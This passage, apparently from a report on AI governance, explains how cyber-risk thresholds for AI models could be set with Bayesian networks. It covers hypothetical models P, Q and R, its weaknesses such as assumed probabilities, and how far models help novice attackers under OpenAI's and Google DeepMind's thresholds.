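A rule can also set its limit on the probability of harm, with skill as only one of the inputs. A proposal from January 2026 would set cyber risk thresholds this way, using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. Evaluators enter observations, such as test results, and the network calculates updated probabilities for the other quantities.

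The three models P, Q and R can illustrate the idea. Suppose a successful attack depends on the model's two skills and on who is using it. Some attackers can do the network part themselves 90% of the time, and the rest rely on the model for everything. The chance that an attempted attack succeeds is then as follows:

| Share of attackers with network skills | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 18% | 30% |
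| 10% | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 40% |

With a limit of 35%, all three models are acceptable if few attackers have network skills, but P and R are unacceptable if half of them do. P becomes more dangerous than R once that share passes 28%. The test scores are the same in every row, so a rule based on scores alone relies on an unstated assumption about the share. The network makes that assumption explicit, so a critic can change it.

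This approach also handles missing results. If nobody has tested a model's ability to attack a network from outside, the approach uses a range of possibilities for that skill instead of requiring a pass or a fail. It can show which further test would do most to change the decision, and so how experts should spend their next week.

Its weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Nobody knows what share of attackers have network skills, and in this example that share would decide the outcome. A developer eager to release a model could pick a low figure, and the result would still look precise. A careful rule would therefore require results for a range of assumptions and base the decision on the less favourable ones.

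Whoever builds the network also has to decide how the skills are related. The calculation for R multiplied 0.55 by 0.55 because it treated the two parts of the attack as independent. If R instead managed both parts on some targets and neither on the rest, it would succeed 55% of the time when working alone, not 30%. A Bayesian network can represent either case, but its builder has to know which is right, and that depends on the unresolved question of how many abilities lie behind cyber skill.

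The other large unknown is how much a model helps a novice, which is the concern of RAND's work. A scale built from models' own results can't measure this. Suppose a model completes a task 40% of the time alone and a novice 5% of the time. Together they might succeed 70% of the time if the novice notices when the model is stuck and restarts it, or only 30% of the time if the novice keeps steering it in the wrong direction. Two models with identical scores could also differ in how much they help, for example if only one explains its difficulties clearly.

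OpenAI's thresholds treat help to novices differently in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A study with human participants tests almost exactly that. The cyber thresholds don't mention novices. The High level covers removing the bottlenecks that limit cyber operations, "including by" automation, so a broad reading might include a model that turned many novices into capable attackers without automating anything. The Critical level depends on what a model can do with little or no human help, so even a dramatic result with novices wouldn't be enough to reach it. Studies with human participants are more directly relevant to Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, which emphasizes help to attackers.

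Human studies are too slow to decide every release. Researchers have to recruit participants, and people who have practised a task with one model can't attempt it afresh with the next. Developers may also have little time, as when OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first reporting that the model might be Critical. It would be more practical to test a few models of varying strength and compare how much they help novices with how well they score alone. If the models that score higher alone also help novices more, later models could be judged from their scores with some confidence. Otherwise, a developer that watches only those scores could miss a model that makes novices dangerous.
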